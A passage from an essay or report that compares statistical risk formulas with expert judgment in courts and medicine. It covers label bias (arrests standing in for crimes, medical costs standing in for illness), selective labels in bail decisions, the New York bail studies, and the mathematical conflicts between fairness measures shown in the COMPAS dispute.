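The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information than the formula. The size of the formula's advantage varies. It disappeared for two of the five outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for formulas being less accurate for new people than for the people whose data were used to build them.

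The older evidence on predicting crime, the kind of prediction that matters most for courts, was poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the earlier reviews and found that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89 percent had serious flaws. Many of these studies used legal decisions in place of actual predictions, counting a parole board's refusal as a prediction that the prisoner would commit a new crime. But a board may refuse parole to a prisoner it thinks harmless because the original offence was serious.

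A newer meta-analysis avoids this problem by including only direct comparisons. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies and 45,673 judgments. Risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than people did without a tool, even after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies. This supports risk scores more strongly than the older reviews did.

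A tool can beat unaided judgment and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In one meta-analysis summarised by Palo Alto University, only 41 percent of the people whom violence risk tools rated high risk went on to commit a violent offence. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* points out that a high rate of false alarms discredited clinical assessments of dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s.

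Recent results from medicine are mixed. The formulas are far more elaborate, but a better formula can't make up for facts that are only weakly related to the outcome. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure*, a model scored 79 out of 100 at predicting which very small newborns would grow poorly, and the median clinician scored 52. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* found that a model made correct predictions for about 67 percent of self-injury patients and clinicians for about 63 percent, a gap that chance could easily explain. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists and a model were each right only about half the time about whether symptoms would remit. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that newer methods were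 no better than traditional scales. The newer methods rated as low risk more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide.

### Why a fixed rule helps

Most of the formulas in the older studies contained nothing that an expert did not know. Their main advantage was applying the same weights every time.

Suppose a judge estimates the risk that defendants will miss a hearing, based on whether they have missed one before and whether they have another charge pending. The true risk is 10 percent for defendants with neither. A past missed hearing adds 20 percentage points and a pending charge adds 10. The judge swaps these weights, adding 10 points for a past missed hearing and 20 for a pending charge. She is also inconsistent. Her estimate is 10 points above the figure her weights give in a random half of her cases, and 10 points below it in the other half.

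Someone who knows nothing about the true risks could average the judge's past estimates for each kind of defendant. The random highs and lows would cancel, leaving a formula that applies her usual weights, including the mistaken ones. The table compares this formula with the judge and with a rule that gives each fact 15 points, assuming the four kinds of defendant are equally common.

| Defendant | True risk (%) | Judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Equal weights |
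|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10 | 0 or 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Pending charge only | 20 | 20 or 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Missed hearing only | 30 | 10 or 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Both facts | 40 | 30 or 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Average squared error | | 150 | 50 | 12.5 |

The formula makes all of the judge's systematic mistakes, but its total error is only a third of hers because it removes her noise, which contributed 100 of her total error of 150. This improvement didn't require data on which defendants came to court.

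Psychologists call such a formula a model of the judge, and it works in real cases as well as invented ones. Kuncel and colleagues, citing work by Lewis Goldberg from 1970, report that these models consistently outperform the people they are fitted to. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that experts are valuable because they treat each case differently. It also means that a machine can be more accurate than a judge while preserving every prejudice that she applies consistently.

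The last column of the table illustrates a related finding. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied formulas whose weights nobody had optimised, which he called improper. He found that they too predicted numerical outcomes such as grades better than intuition did, and that equal weights worked well. Someone still has to choose relevant facts and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but after that the exact weights often matter little.

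Dawes gave the example of a rule that predicted whether couples were happy from whether they had sex more often than they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often, so the rule was right about 40 of the 42 couples (Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*).

Equal weights can predict well because they need no fitting, so they cannot pick up chance patterns in a sample as optimised weights do. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman as saying that an equally weighted formula is likely to predict new cases as well as one with optimised weights. This may be slightly generous to equal weights, since weighted formulas did better than simple sums in Grove and Meehl's larger collection of studies. But Grove and Meehl note that the gain from optimal weights need not be large.

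### When the expert knows something the formula does not

The judge in the example was less accurate than the formula fitted to her because her departures from her usual policy were random. Suppose instead that she raised an estimate by 10 points only when something outside the formula, such as a defendant's plan to leave the city, really did raise the risk by 10 points, and lowered it only when something really did lower the risk. Her average squared error would then be 50, and the formula's would be 150. She would be just as inconsistent with her usual policy as before, so only evidence about outcomes can show whether such departures are skill or random error.

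Meehl recognised that a person may know something important that a formula leaves out. He imagined a Professor Glotz who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays. A table of past behaviour would predict that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg would predict that he won't. Judges see similar cases, such as a defendant whose record shows a missed hearing but not that he was in hospital that day. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) offers this kind of unrecorded information as one explanation of why people still make most high-stakes predictions.

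Experts also see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none. Meehl's answer was to record when experts say that a case is different, and check how often they are right. Kuncel and colleagues report that when researchers look for this kind of insight, beyond what a simple formula captures, they usually find little or none. In the trial on self-injury, researchers found no link between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy, and adding the clinician's prediction to the model's did not improve on the model alone. Grove and Meehl found that training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with formulas.

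Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse against formulas when the information included an interview, even though meeting a person lets an expert notice things that no form records. Interviews can still be useful, because an interviewer's rating can go into a formula as one fact among several. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that people collect information well but combine it poorly. In court, that would mean letting the judge assess a witness or a defendant's circumstances, then using a rule to combine those assessments with the other facts.

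The general record has at least one substantial exception. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies and found that, in the first 24 hours of intensive care, doctors were more accurate than scoring systems at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would die. The doctors could see the patients, so they may have noticed decisive facts that the scores left out. But they may also have affected the outcomes, since a doctor who expects a patient to die may treat that patient less aggressively.

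A similar problem arises whenever the people who make a prediction also help to record the outcome. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman compared a 30-item scale with psychiatrists' forecasts of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Hospital staff then rated the results at a meeting, and Grove and Meehl think the forecasts probably biased these ratings in the psychiatrists' favour. Even so, the scale was right about 81 percent of the time across all 343 patients, against 45 percent for the psychiatrists. Knowing the prediction can also bias ratings in a formula's favour, for instance if a supervisor who has seen a worker's test scores lets them influence the worker's rating.

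Recht argues that the contest favours formulas almost by definition. Suppose a share *q* of the people with the same recorded facts will miss a hearing, and a predictor gives each of them the same probability *p*. The average squared error of those predictions is:

average squared error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is irreducible error. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the best prediction is the rate for the whole group. Past records are the obvious way to estimate that rate. Recht says that once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average error, the statistician is bound to do better.

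This argument explains a good deal, but the experiments are still necessary. It assumes that everyone with the same recorded facts must get the same prediction, which rules out broken-leg cases. In most of the studies, the experts had additional information that they could have used to beat the group rate. They generally failed to do so, which the argument alone could not have shown. The argument also assumes that future rates will resemble past ones, and Recht warns that formulas become less accurate as populations change.

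His objection is stronger when it concerns which questions are used to compare formulas with experts. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers, information that a machine can read, and outcomes that someone can check. He thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Predicting whether a defendant will come to court fits these limits well, but interpreting an ambiguous contract or deciding how much mercy an offender deserves does not. The evidence therefore supports a points table like the Public Safety Assessment far more directly than it supports a language model that drafts an arbitration award. The evidence also comes from fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same case. A language model may not, so its consistency has to be tested.

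### Laypeople and rules of thumb

Some experiments seem to undermine the record of formulas outperforming experts. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people without legal training to predict which defendants would reoffend, and found their predictions as accurate as those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. If untrained people can predict as well as COMPAS, the case for using it looks weak.

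However, the participants learned immediately after each prediction whether it was correct, which judges seldom do. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues replied in 2020 with experiments in which some participants got no such feedback. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that people did considerably worse in the studies without it. The review also cites Sharad Goel and colleagues, who argue that judges face much messier information than these participants did, including police reports and victims' statements. People therefore did best under conditions in which a formula also does well.

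That reply is only a partial defense of the risk score. Dressel and Farid still showed that COMPAS was no more accurate than laypeople who had clean information and practice, which is a modest standard for a commercial product. Their result also suggests that courts could help judges predict better without a machine, by telling them what happened to the defendants they released. This feedback would be incomplete, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. The same missing information complicates a well-known study of bail in New York, in which an algorithm appeared to predict better than judges.

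The success of formulas may also seem to conflict with Gigerenzer's evidence that people do well with simple heuristics. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) considers three explanations: that the contests between formulas and experts are unrealistic, that the findings about heuristics do not apply to expert work, or that experts do use simple heuristics, but these are only the best a brain can manage in the time. In 2008 Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues argued that the two sets of findings need not contradict each other.

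A heuristic that someone writes down and applies to every case seems to count as a mechanical rule in Meehl's sense, however simple it is. Grove and Meehl's collection includes rules that divide people by a cutoff on a single fact. When the take-the-best heuristic predicts well in a computer test, the computer applies it without exceptions, which a tired or distracted person may not do. The three questions that described London magistrates' bail decisions would count as a formula if the court printed them on a card and followed it. A court may therefore not need AI to be consistent.

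### What greater accuracy leaves open

The evidence indicates that a fixed rule usually predicts at least as well as an expert, and often better, when the facts are on file and the outcome is recorded. But *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that researchers have mostly tested definite predictions, that something will or will not happen, and seldom estimates of risk. A judge setting bail needs an estimate of risk, because a defendant with a 5 percent chance of missing a hearing and one with a 45 percent chance both get the prediction "will appear", but a court might reasonably treat them differently.

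Greater overall accuracy also doesn't show how the remaining errors are divided between groups. Suppose an expert misjudges 15 of the 50 people in each of two groups, 30 in all. A formula that misjudges 5 people in the first group and 20 in the second makes only 25 mistakes, but the second group was better off with the expert. The meta-analyses compare totals, so they cannot reveal such a pattern.

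These comparisons also don't test whether the recorded outcome was the right thing to predict. Kuncel and colleagues' measures of success at work included supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate some workers, a formula that predicts the ratings more accurately will underrate those workers more reliably, and this will count as an improvement.

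## Checking the outcome the machine was trained to predict

Court data can have the same flaw as supervisors' ratings. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but nobody has a complete record of crimes, so developers train a risk score to predict a recorded outcome, called a label, which is often an arrest. A score can predict arrests perfectly and still be biased in predicting crime.

### When arrests stand in for crimes

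Suppose that 20 percent of the people in both Group A and Group B commit a single offence, and that police never arrest an innocent person. Police patrol Group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so half of its offences lead to an arrest, compared with a quarter of Group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Arrests | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |

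A score that matched these arrest rates exactly would be 10 percent for everyone in Group A and 5 percent for everyone in Group B. A court that detained anyone who scored above 7 percent would detain all of Group A and none of Group B, even though the two groups are equally likely to offend.

The developers would not find the problem in their own tests, because they would compare the score with new arrests, which it predicts without systematic error. A larger sample would only make them surer of the arrest rates. As an estimate of offending, the score is 10 points too low for Group A and 15 points too low for Group B.

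Removing each person's group from the data may not help, because an address can reveal it. If the developers could remove every trace of group membership, everyone would score 7.5 percent. That score would predict arrests less accurately, but it would correctly reflect that the two groups are equally risky. When the label is flawed, information that improves the prediction can make the score more biased.

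Missed hearings are a safer label in this respect, because the court itself records them and they depend much less on where police patrol. A judge who uses the Public Safety Assessment therefore has more reason to trust its comparison of groups on missed hearings than on arrests.

Nobody knows how closely the example matches a real city, since undetected offences leave no record. To measure the harm a bad label does, researchers need data on both the label and what it stands in for. The clearest case comes from medicine, where a hospital had data on both.

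### Medical spending in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that selects patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. American health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The software did not use race. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. This was reasonable, because sicker patients usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money.

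The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The score was roughly calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs on average. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs, and the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination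 by doctors. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* similarly attributes the gap to unequal access to care. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of costs had to underrate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the Black share of patients enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent if the hospital had kept replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally sick.

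A count of diagnoses is also an imperfect label, since people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. This would probably make the true gap larger. The researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, and found that at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

They then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label: total costs, avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have seen little reason to worry about the choice of label. But Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model was trained on total costs and 26.7 percent when it was trained on chronic conditions.

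Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the people enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and picking the ones with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9 percent. A judge who receives a risk score based on arrests may be in a worse position than these doctors, who had the patients' medical records.

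Developers can look for a bad label before they build a system. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same health-cost problem. The method could identify the least biased of the three labels with data on only 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available. But all three labels had been recorded, and no such method can select "offences committed" as the label if the only records are of arrests.

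### The missing outcomes of people in jail

Even a good label is missing for many defendants. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which people have a recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict.

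Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge meets them all, releases 60 and detains the other 40. Of the 60 released, 6 miss a hearing. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will predict that people with this file miss hearings 10 percent of the time, and will probably recommend releasing all 100.

Whether that is good advice depends on why the judge detained those 40 people. If she noticed something not in the file, such as a defendant repeatedly saying he was about to leave the city, perhaps 20 of the 40 would have missed a hearing. The true rate for the whole group would then be 26 percent, and the algorithm would be badly wrong. If her choices were arbitrary and the 40 were no different from the 60, the algorithm is right, and she jailed 36 people who would have come to court. The records are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one is true.

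More data of the same kind cannot settle this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what researchers can learn when judges know things that aren't in the data. In general, researchers can only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single figure, they have to assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, those released and those detained were alike, and that defendants of every type had some chance of release. The first assumption means that judges notice nothing useful outside the file, and whether that is true is often the point in dispute.

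### How lenient and strict judges help

The way courts assign judges can supply some of the missing information. New York City rotates its judges through court shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges should therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' cases show what happens when a court releases people whom a strict judge would have jailed.

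Suppose each judge sees 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 27 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 18 miss one. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and let an algorithm choose the 20 it rates riskiest to detain. If 12 of those 20 missed a hearing, the 70 still free include 15 who did. The algorithm has then released as many people as the strict judge, with 15 missed hearings instead of 18.

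This test can show what would happen if an algorithm detained more people than a lenient judge did, but not what would happen if it released people whom even she detained. It also favors the algorithm somewhat, because the judge has already removed ten defendants after seeing them in person.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this chance assignment to compare an algorithm with New York's bail judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Sunstein bases his claim that an algorithm is less biased than judges on this study. In their simulation, a court that followed the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer defendants with no increase in crime. The court could have made such gains while reducing racial disparities.

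These are large effects, but the simulation depends on several assumptions. Jailing 41.9 percent fewer people would mean releasing many whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. The simulation also treats the algorithm's recommendations as final decisions, whereas real judges can ignore them.

"Crime" in the headline figures means failing to appear in court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) also describes the city's judges as trying to predict this outcome. If the judges were more worried about violence, they could look bad at predicting missed hearings while doing well at what they cared about. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes for this reason and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, so it is unlikely that the judges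 were simply pursuing a different goal.

Later work supports a narrower claim about individual judges. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The other judges may make such mistakes too, but the estimate doesn't show that most of them do.

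Two of the study's five authors also have an interest in the subject. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge that the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency funded the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which built an algorithm for New York City.

### The same test for judges and algorithms

Kleinberg and colleagues mainly asked who predicts better. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) asked whether New York's judges released white and Black defendants at different rates when they were equally likely to commit misconduct (missing a hearing or being arrested again). They then applied the same test to algorithms. Together, their two studies come closest to a like-for-like comparison of group bias in human judges and machines.

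Here too, nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, but the researchers needed to know only the average risk in each group. An example with an invented judge who sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants can show why.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants the judge releases | 81 | 71 |
| Released defendants who commit misconduct | 18 | 20 |
| Defendants who would do so if all were free (estimated) | 30 | 40 |
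| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 18/30 = 60% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 63/70 = 90% | 51/60 = 85% |

The judge releases white defendants 10 percentage points more often. Some of that gap reflects the higher average risk among Black defendants. To remove this part, we compare people who would behave the same way. The gap is 10 points among those who would commit misconduct, who make up 35 percent of all the defendants, and 5 points among the other 65 percent:

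(0.35 × 10) + (0.65 × 5) = 6.75 points

So about two-thirds of the gap is what Arnold and colleagues call unwarranted disparity, or discrimination. Their term covers prejudice, mistaken stereotypes, and the use of accurate generalisations about a race to judge individuals.

Everything in the table comes from court records except the estimate of how many defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. The cases of a judge who released everyone would show that rate directly for each group. New York had no such judge, though some released at least 85 percent of defendants, so the researchers plotted misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate and extended the trend to 100 percent. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

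In their most conservative estimates, Arnold and colleagues found that 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap in release rates were unwarranted, and that 87 percent of judges discriminated against Black defendants. Controlling for criminal history and the type of charge reduced the unwarranted gap by only 17 percent. They argue against such controls in any case, because a judge can discriminate by giving too much weight to a criminal record.

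In the second study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) trained a machine-learning model on released defendants, without data on their race, ethnicity or gender. They set it to recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the same share the judges released. They also tested a simpler formula inspired by a widely used risk score.

| | Total gap in release rates (points) | Unwarranted gap (points) |
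|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Machine-learning model | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Simpler formula | 9.1 | 6.7 |

By this measure, both algorithms were more biased against Black defendants than the judges were on average. This is strong evidence against the idea that a machine must be racially neutral if it isn't given anyone's race. The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain because they depend on extending a trend beyond the judges New York actually had, but other ways of estimating the trend gave slightly larger gaps for the machine-learning model.

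The comparison does not show that the judges made better decisions. A court that released 73 percent of defendants by lottery would have no unwarranted gap, but its decisions would be useless. The judges' gap may likewise be smaller partly because their decisions are noisy, which weakens the link between a defendant's record and the result. An algorithm applies the same weights every time, so a racial difference in the records has its full effect on the result.

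Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities in the same city, but they were showing what a designer could achieve. Arnold and colleagues measured what happened when the designers left race out of the algorithm and did nothing else about it. The studies also used different labels and different measures of disparity.

### Correcting the algorithm

A third paper by the same economists, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), explains where an algorithm's gap comes from. In a score that adds up weighted facts, each fact contributes:

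(racial difference in that fact, among people with the same potential for misconduct) × (weight of that fact in the score)

Suppose 40 percent of Black defendants and 25 percent of white defendants with the same potential have a past felony conviction, because police and prosecutors have treated them differently. If a conviction adds 10 points to the score, this fact alone raises Black defendants' average score by 1.5 points more than white defendants'. In the New York data, all 12 facts in the model differed by race in this way, and nearly all raised Black defendants' scores. The total difference was 2.5 points, or 8 percent.

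Arnold and colleagues removed the difference by adjusting each fact for race before building the score. They also corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. The new score had no racial gap among people with the same potential, and its mean squared error was 12.1 percent lower. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5 percent and hardly changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then made the score slightly less accurate, although Arnold and colleagues call the overall result a "free lunch".

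They acknowledge that their method has a legal problem. Because the adjustment uses each defendant's race, a court might treat it as intentional discrimination. But leaving the score unadjusted might expose its users to a claim that it has discriminatory effects. Human judges' decisions can be corrected too. In a simulation, Arnold and colleagues found that race-specific quotas on release rates could almost eliminate the judges' unwarranted gap, though quotas would raise similar legal questions.

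All three papers measure bias relative to a label that includes arrests. Arnold and colleagues say they take over-policing and other discrimination outside the bail hearing as given. In the example of Groups A and B, a judge who detained exactly the people whom police would otherwise have arrested would show no gap on their test. Yet she would detain half the offenders in Group A and only a quarter of those in Group B. Their corrected score did give similar results when they used only missed hearings as the label, which is reassuring.

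### Labels for liability and punishment

No later event can serve as the training label for questions of liability or punishment, so developers usually have to use past rulings instead, as the American Arbitration Association did with its construction awards.

What a model learns from judges' rulings depends on how much the judges agree. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), by researchers at Duke University and Sungkyunkwan University, found that small formulas can capture most of the decisions of the judges they studied. But in some cases the judges differed substantially and treated similar defendants unequally.

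Where judges agree, a model trained on their rulings will learn their shared rule, including any shared prejudice. Suppose judges give members of one group 12 months for an offence and members of another 14 months for the same conduct. If developers score models against these past sentences, a model that repeats the disparity will get a perfect score, while a fairer model that gives everyone 13 months will be a month off in every case.

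Where judges disagree, the model may turn a slim majority into a fixed rule. If 55 percent of past awards accepted an email as proper notice under a contract, a system that always gives the most likely ruling will accept email notice every time. This removes the noise, but the size of the majority is not a legal reason for the result, and the other 45 percent may have rested on a better reading of the contract.

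Rulings also have a selective labels problem, because cases that settle produce no ruling. Parties may be more likely to settle when the law is clear, so a model trained on decided cases could learn mostly from unusually close disputes. Using only rulings that survived an appeal might remove some legal errors, but losing parties don't appeal every wrong decision, and some can't afford to.

A better label for legal questions would come from several experienced lawyers who decide the same file independently. Their disagreements would show how much noise the label contains. Developers could first remove names, photographs and other legally irrelevant facts from the file, so that the lawyers' answers could not depend on them. This would not remove prejudice triggered by facts the lawyers still need to see, such as a criminal record. But the method could work reasonably well for questions such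 as whether a builder gave notice in time.

It would work less well for sentencing, where experts may disagree about the purpose of punishment. Developers could avoid that disagreement by using reoffending as the label, but the system would then predict who will commit another crime, and preventing further crime is only one purpose of a sentence. If they averaged the experts' answers instead, they would be choosing a compromise between views of punishment, and they couldn't determine whether it was the right one by measuring accuracy.

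## Why measures of group fairness conflict

Even a score trained on a faultless label can affect groups differently, and there is more than one way to measure the difference. In 2016, two reasonable measures led to opposite conclusions about COMPAS, the commercial risk score whose accuracy laypeople later matched. The dispute drew attention to a mathematical limit on how much fairness anyone can promise from an AI or human judge.

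### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014, and looked up which defendants police arrested for a new offence within two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The counts below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Reoffended" means a new arrest, which is an imperfect measure of whether someone committed a new offence.

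| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, score of 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, score below 5 | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, score of 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, score below 5 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The base rate is the share of all defendants who reoffended. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged as higher risk (805 of 1,795 for Black defendants). The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it failed to flag (532 of 1,901 for Black defendants). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffended (1,369 of 2,174 for Black defendants).

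ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to get a low-risk score.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, rejected this. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects to ProPublica's choice of statistics because they ignore the different base rates. Northpointe preferred to compare PPVs, which were close, at 63 and 59 percent. Other critics checked calibration and found that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. Calibration tests each score separately, whereas PPV combines everyone above a cutoff.

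Equal meaning matters because a judge has to act on the score. COMPAS scores did not mean the same thing for men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2 percent of men with high scores reoffended, compared with 47.5 percent of women. This difference gives judges reason to treat a woman more leniently than a man with the same score, and judges unaware of it would jail women on weaker grounds.

ProPublica's finding about error rates has held up under technical criticism. Some critics thought its cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps in error rates at a higher cutoff too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Having too many reoffenders in the sample distorts the base rates and the PPVs, but it hardly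 affects the two error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

Both sides were therefore right about the measure they had chosen. Chouldechova showed that this was no coincidence.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Take N defendants, of whom a share p will reoffend. A score with a false negative rate of FNR correctly flags the rest of the reoffenders:

true positives = (1 − FNR) × p × N

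For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, which follows from the definition of PPV. Multiplying the true positives by this ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p) × N, the number of people who will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.

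Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and that 50 percent of Group 1 and 20 percent of Group 2 will reoffend. The score has a PPV of 70 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent in both. In Group 1, it flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders as high-risk. They make up 70 percent of everyone flagged, so it also flags 150 of the 500 people who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30 percent. In Group 2, it flags 140 of the 200 reoffenders and 60 of the 800 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 7.5 percent. Someone who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2, even though flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

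A court could require equal false positive rates, but then another measure would have to differ between groups. The table applies the identity to the three possible choices.

| Measures the court equalises | PPV, Groups 1 and 2 | FNR, Groups 1 and 2 | FPR, Groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 7.5% |
| PPV and FPR | 70%, 70% | 82.5%, 30% | 7.5%, 7.5% |
| FNR and FPR | 70%, 37% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

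Equalising positive predictive value (PPV) and false positive rates would mean missing more than four-fifths of the reoffenders in Group 1. Equalising both error rates instead would mean that most people flagged in Group 2 would not reoffend.

Equal error rates also make the gap between the shares flagged in each group smaller than the gap in base rates. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) proves that the gap in shares flagged then equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). In the last row of the table, that is 30 × 0.4 = 12 points, with 50 percent of Group 1 flagged and 38 percent of Group 2. Someone who thinks that biased policing exaggerates the difference between the groups may welcome the smaller gap, while someone who trusts the data will see it as an error.

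Different base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders was 1.63 times as high among Black defendants as among white ones. By the identity, if PPVs and false negative rates had been equal, the Black false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times the white one. It was actually 1.91 times as high because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants only partly offset. So if the PPVs were to be equal, the different base rates made some gap in error rates unavoidable, but not the particular gaps in false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica found.

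Chouldechova also calculated how such gaps would affect sentences. If a court adds a fixed amount to the sentence of everyone flagged, the average difference in extra punishment between the two groups' non-reoffenders is that amount multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. With the rates in the first row of the table, a 12-month addition would give non-reoffenders in Group 1 an average of 2.7 months more than those in Group 2. The calculation assumes that a high score brings a penalty. If it instead brought help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the people who lost out would be those who needed help but scored low.

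### The same conflict without a cutoff

Giving judges the score itself, without a cutoff, does not avoid the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people without the event have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with the event. The last two conditions are versions of equal false positive and false negative rates for scores without a cutoff.

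The proof takes a few lines. Call the average score of people without the event x, and the average score of people with it y. If a score is calibrated, its average across a whole group must equal the group's base rate p, because 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent have the event, and the same holds at every other score. A share 1 − p of the group averages x and a share p averages y, so:

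(1 − p)x + py = p

Rearranging this gives:

p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone without the event scores 0 and everyone with it scores 100 percent. In that case x = 0 and y = 1, and the right-hand side is zero divided by zero.

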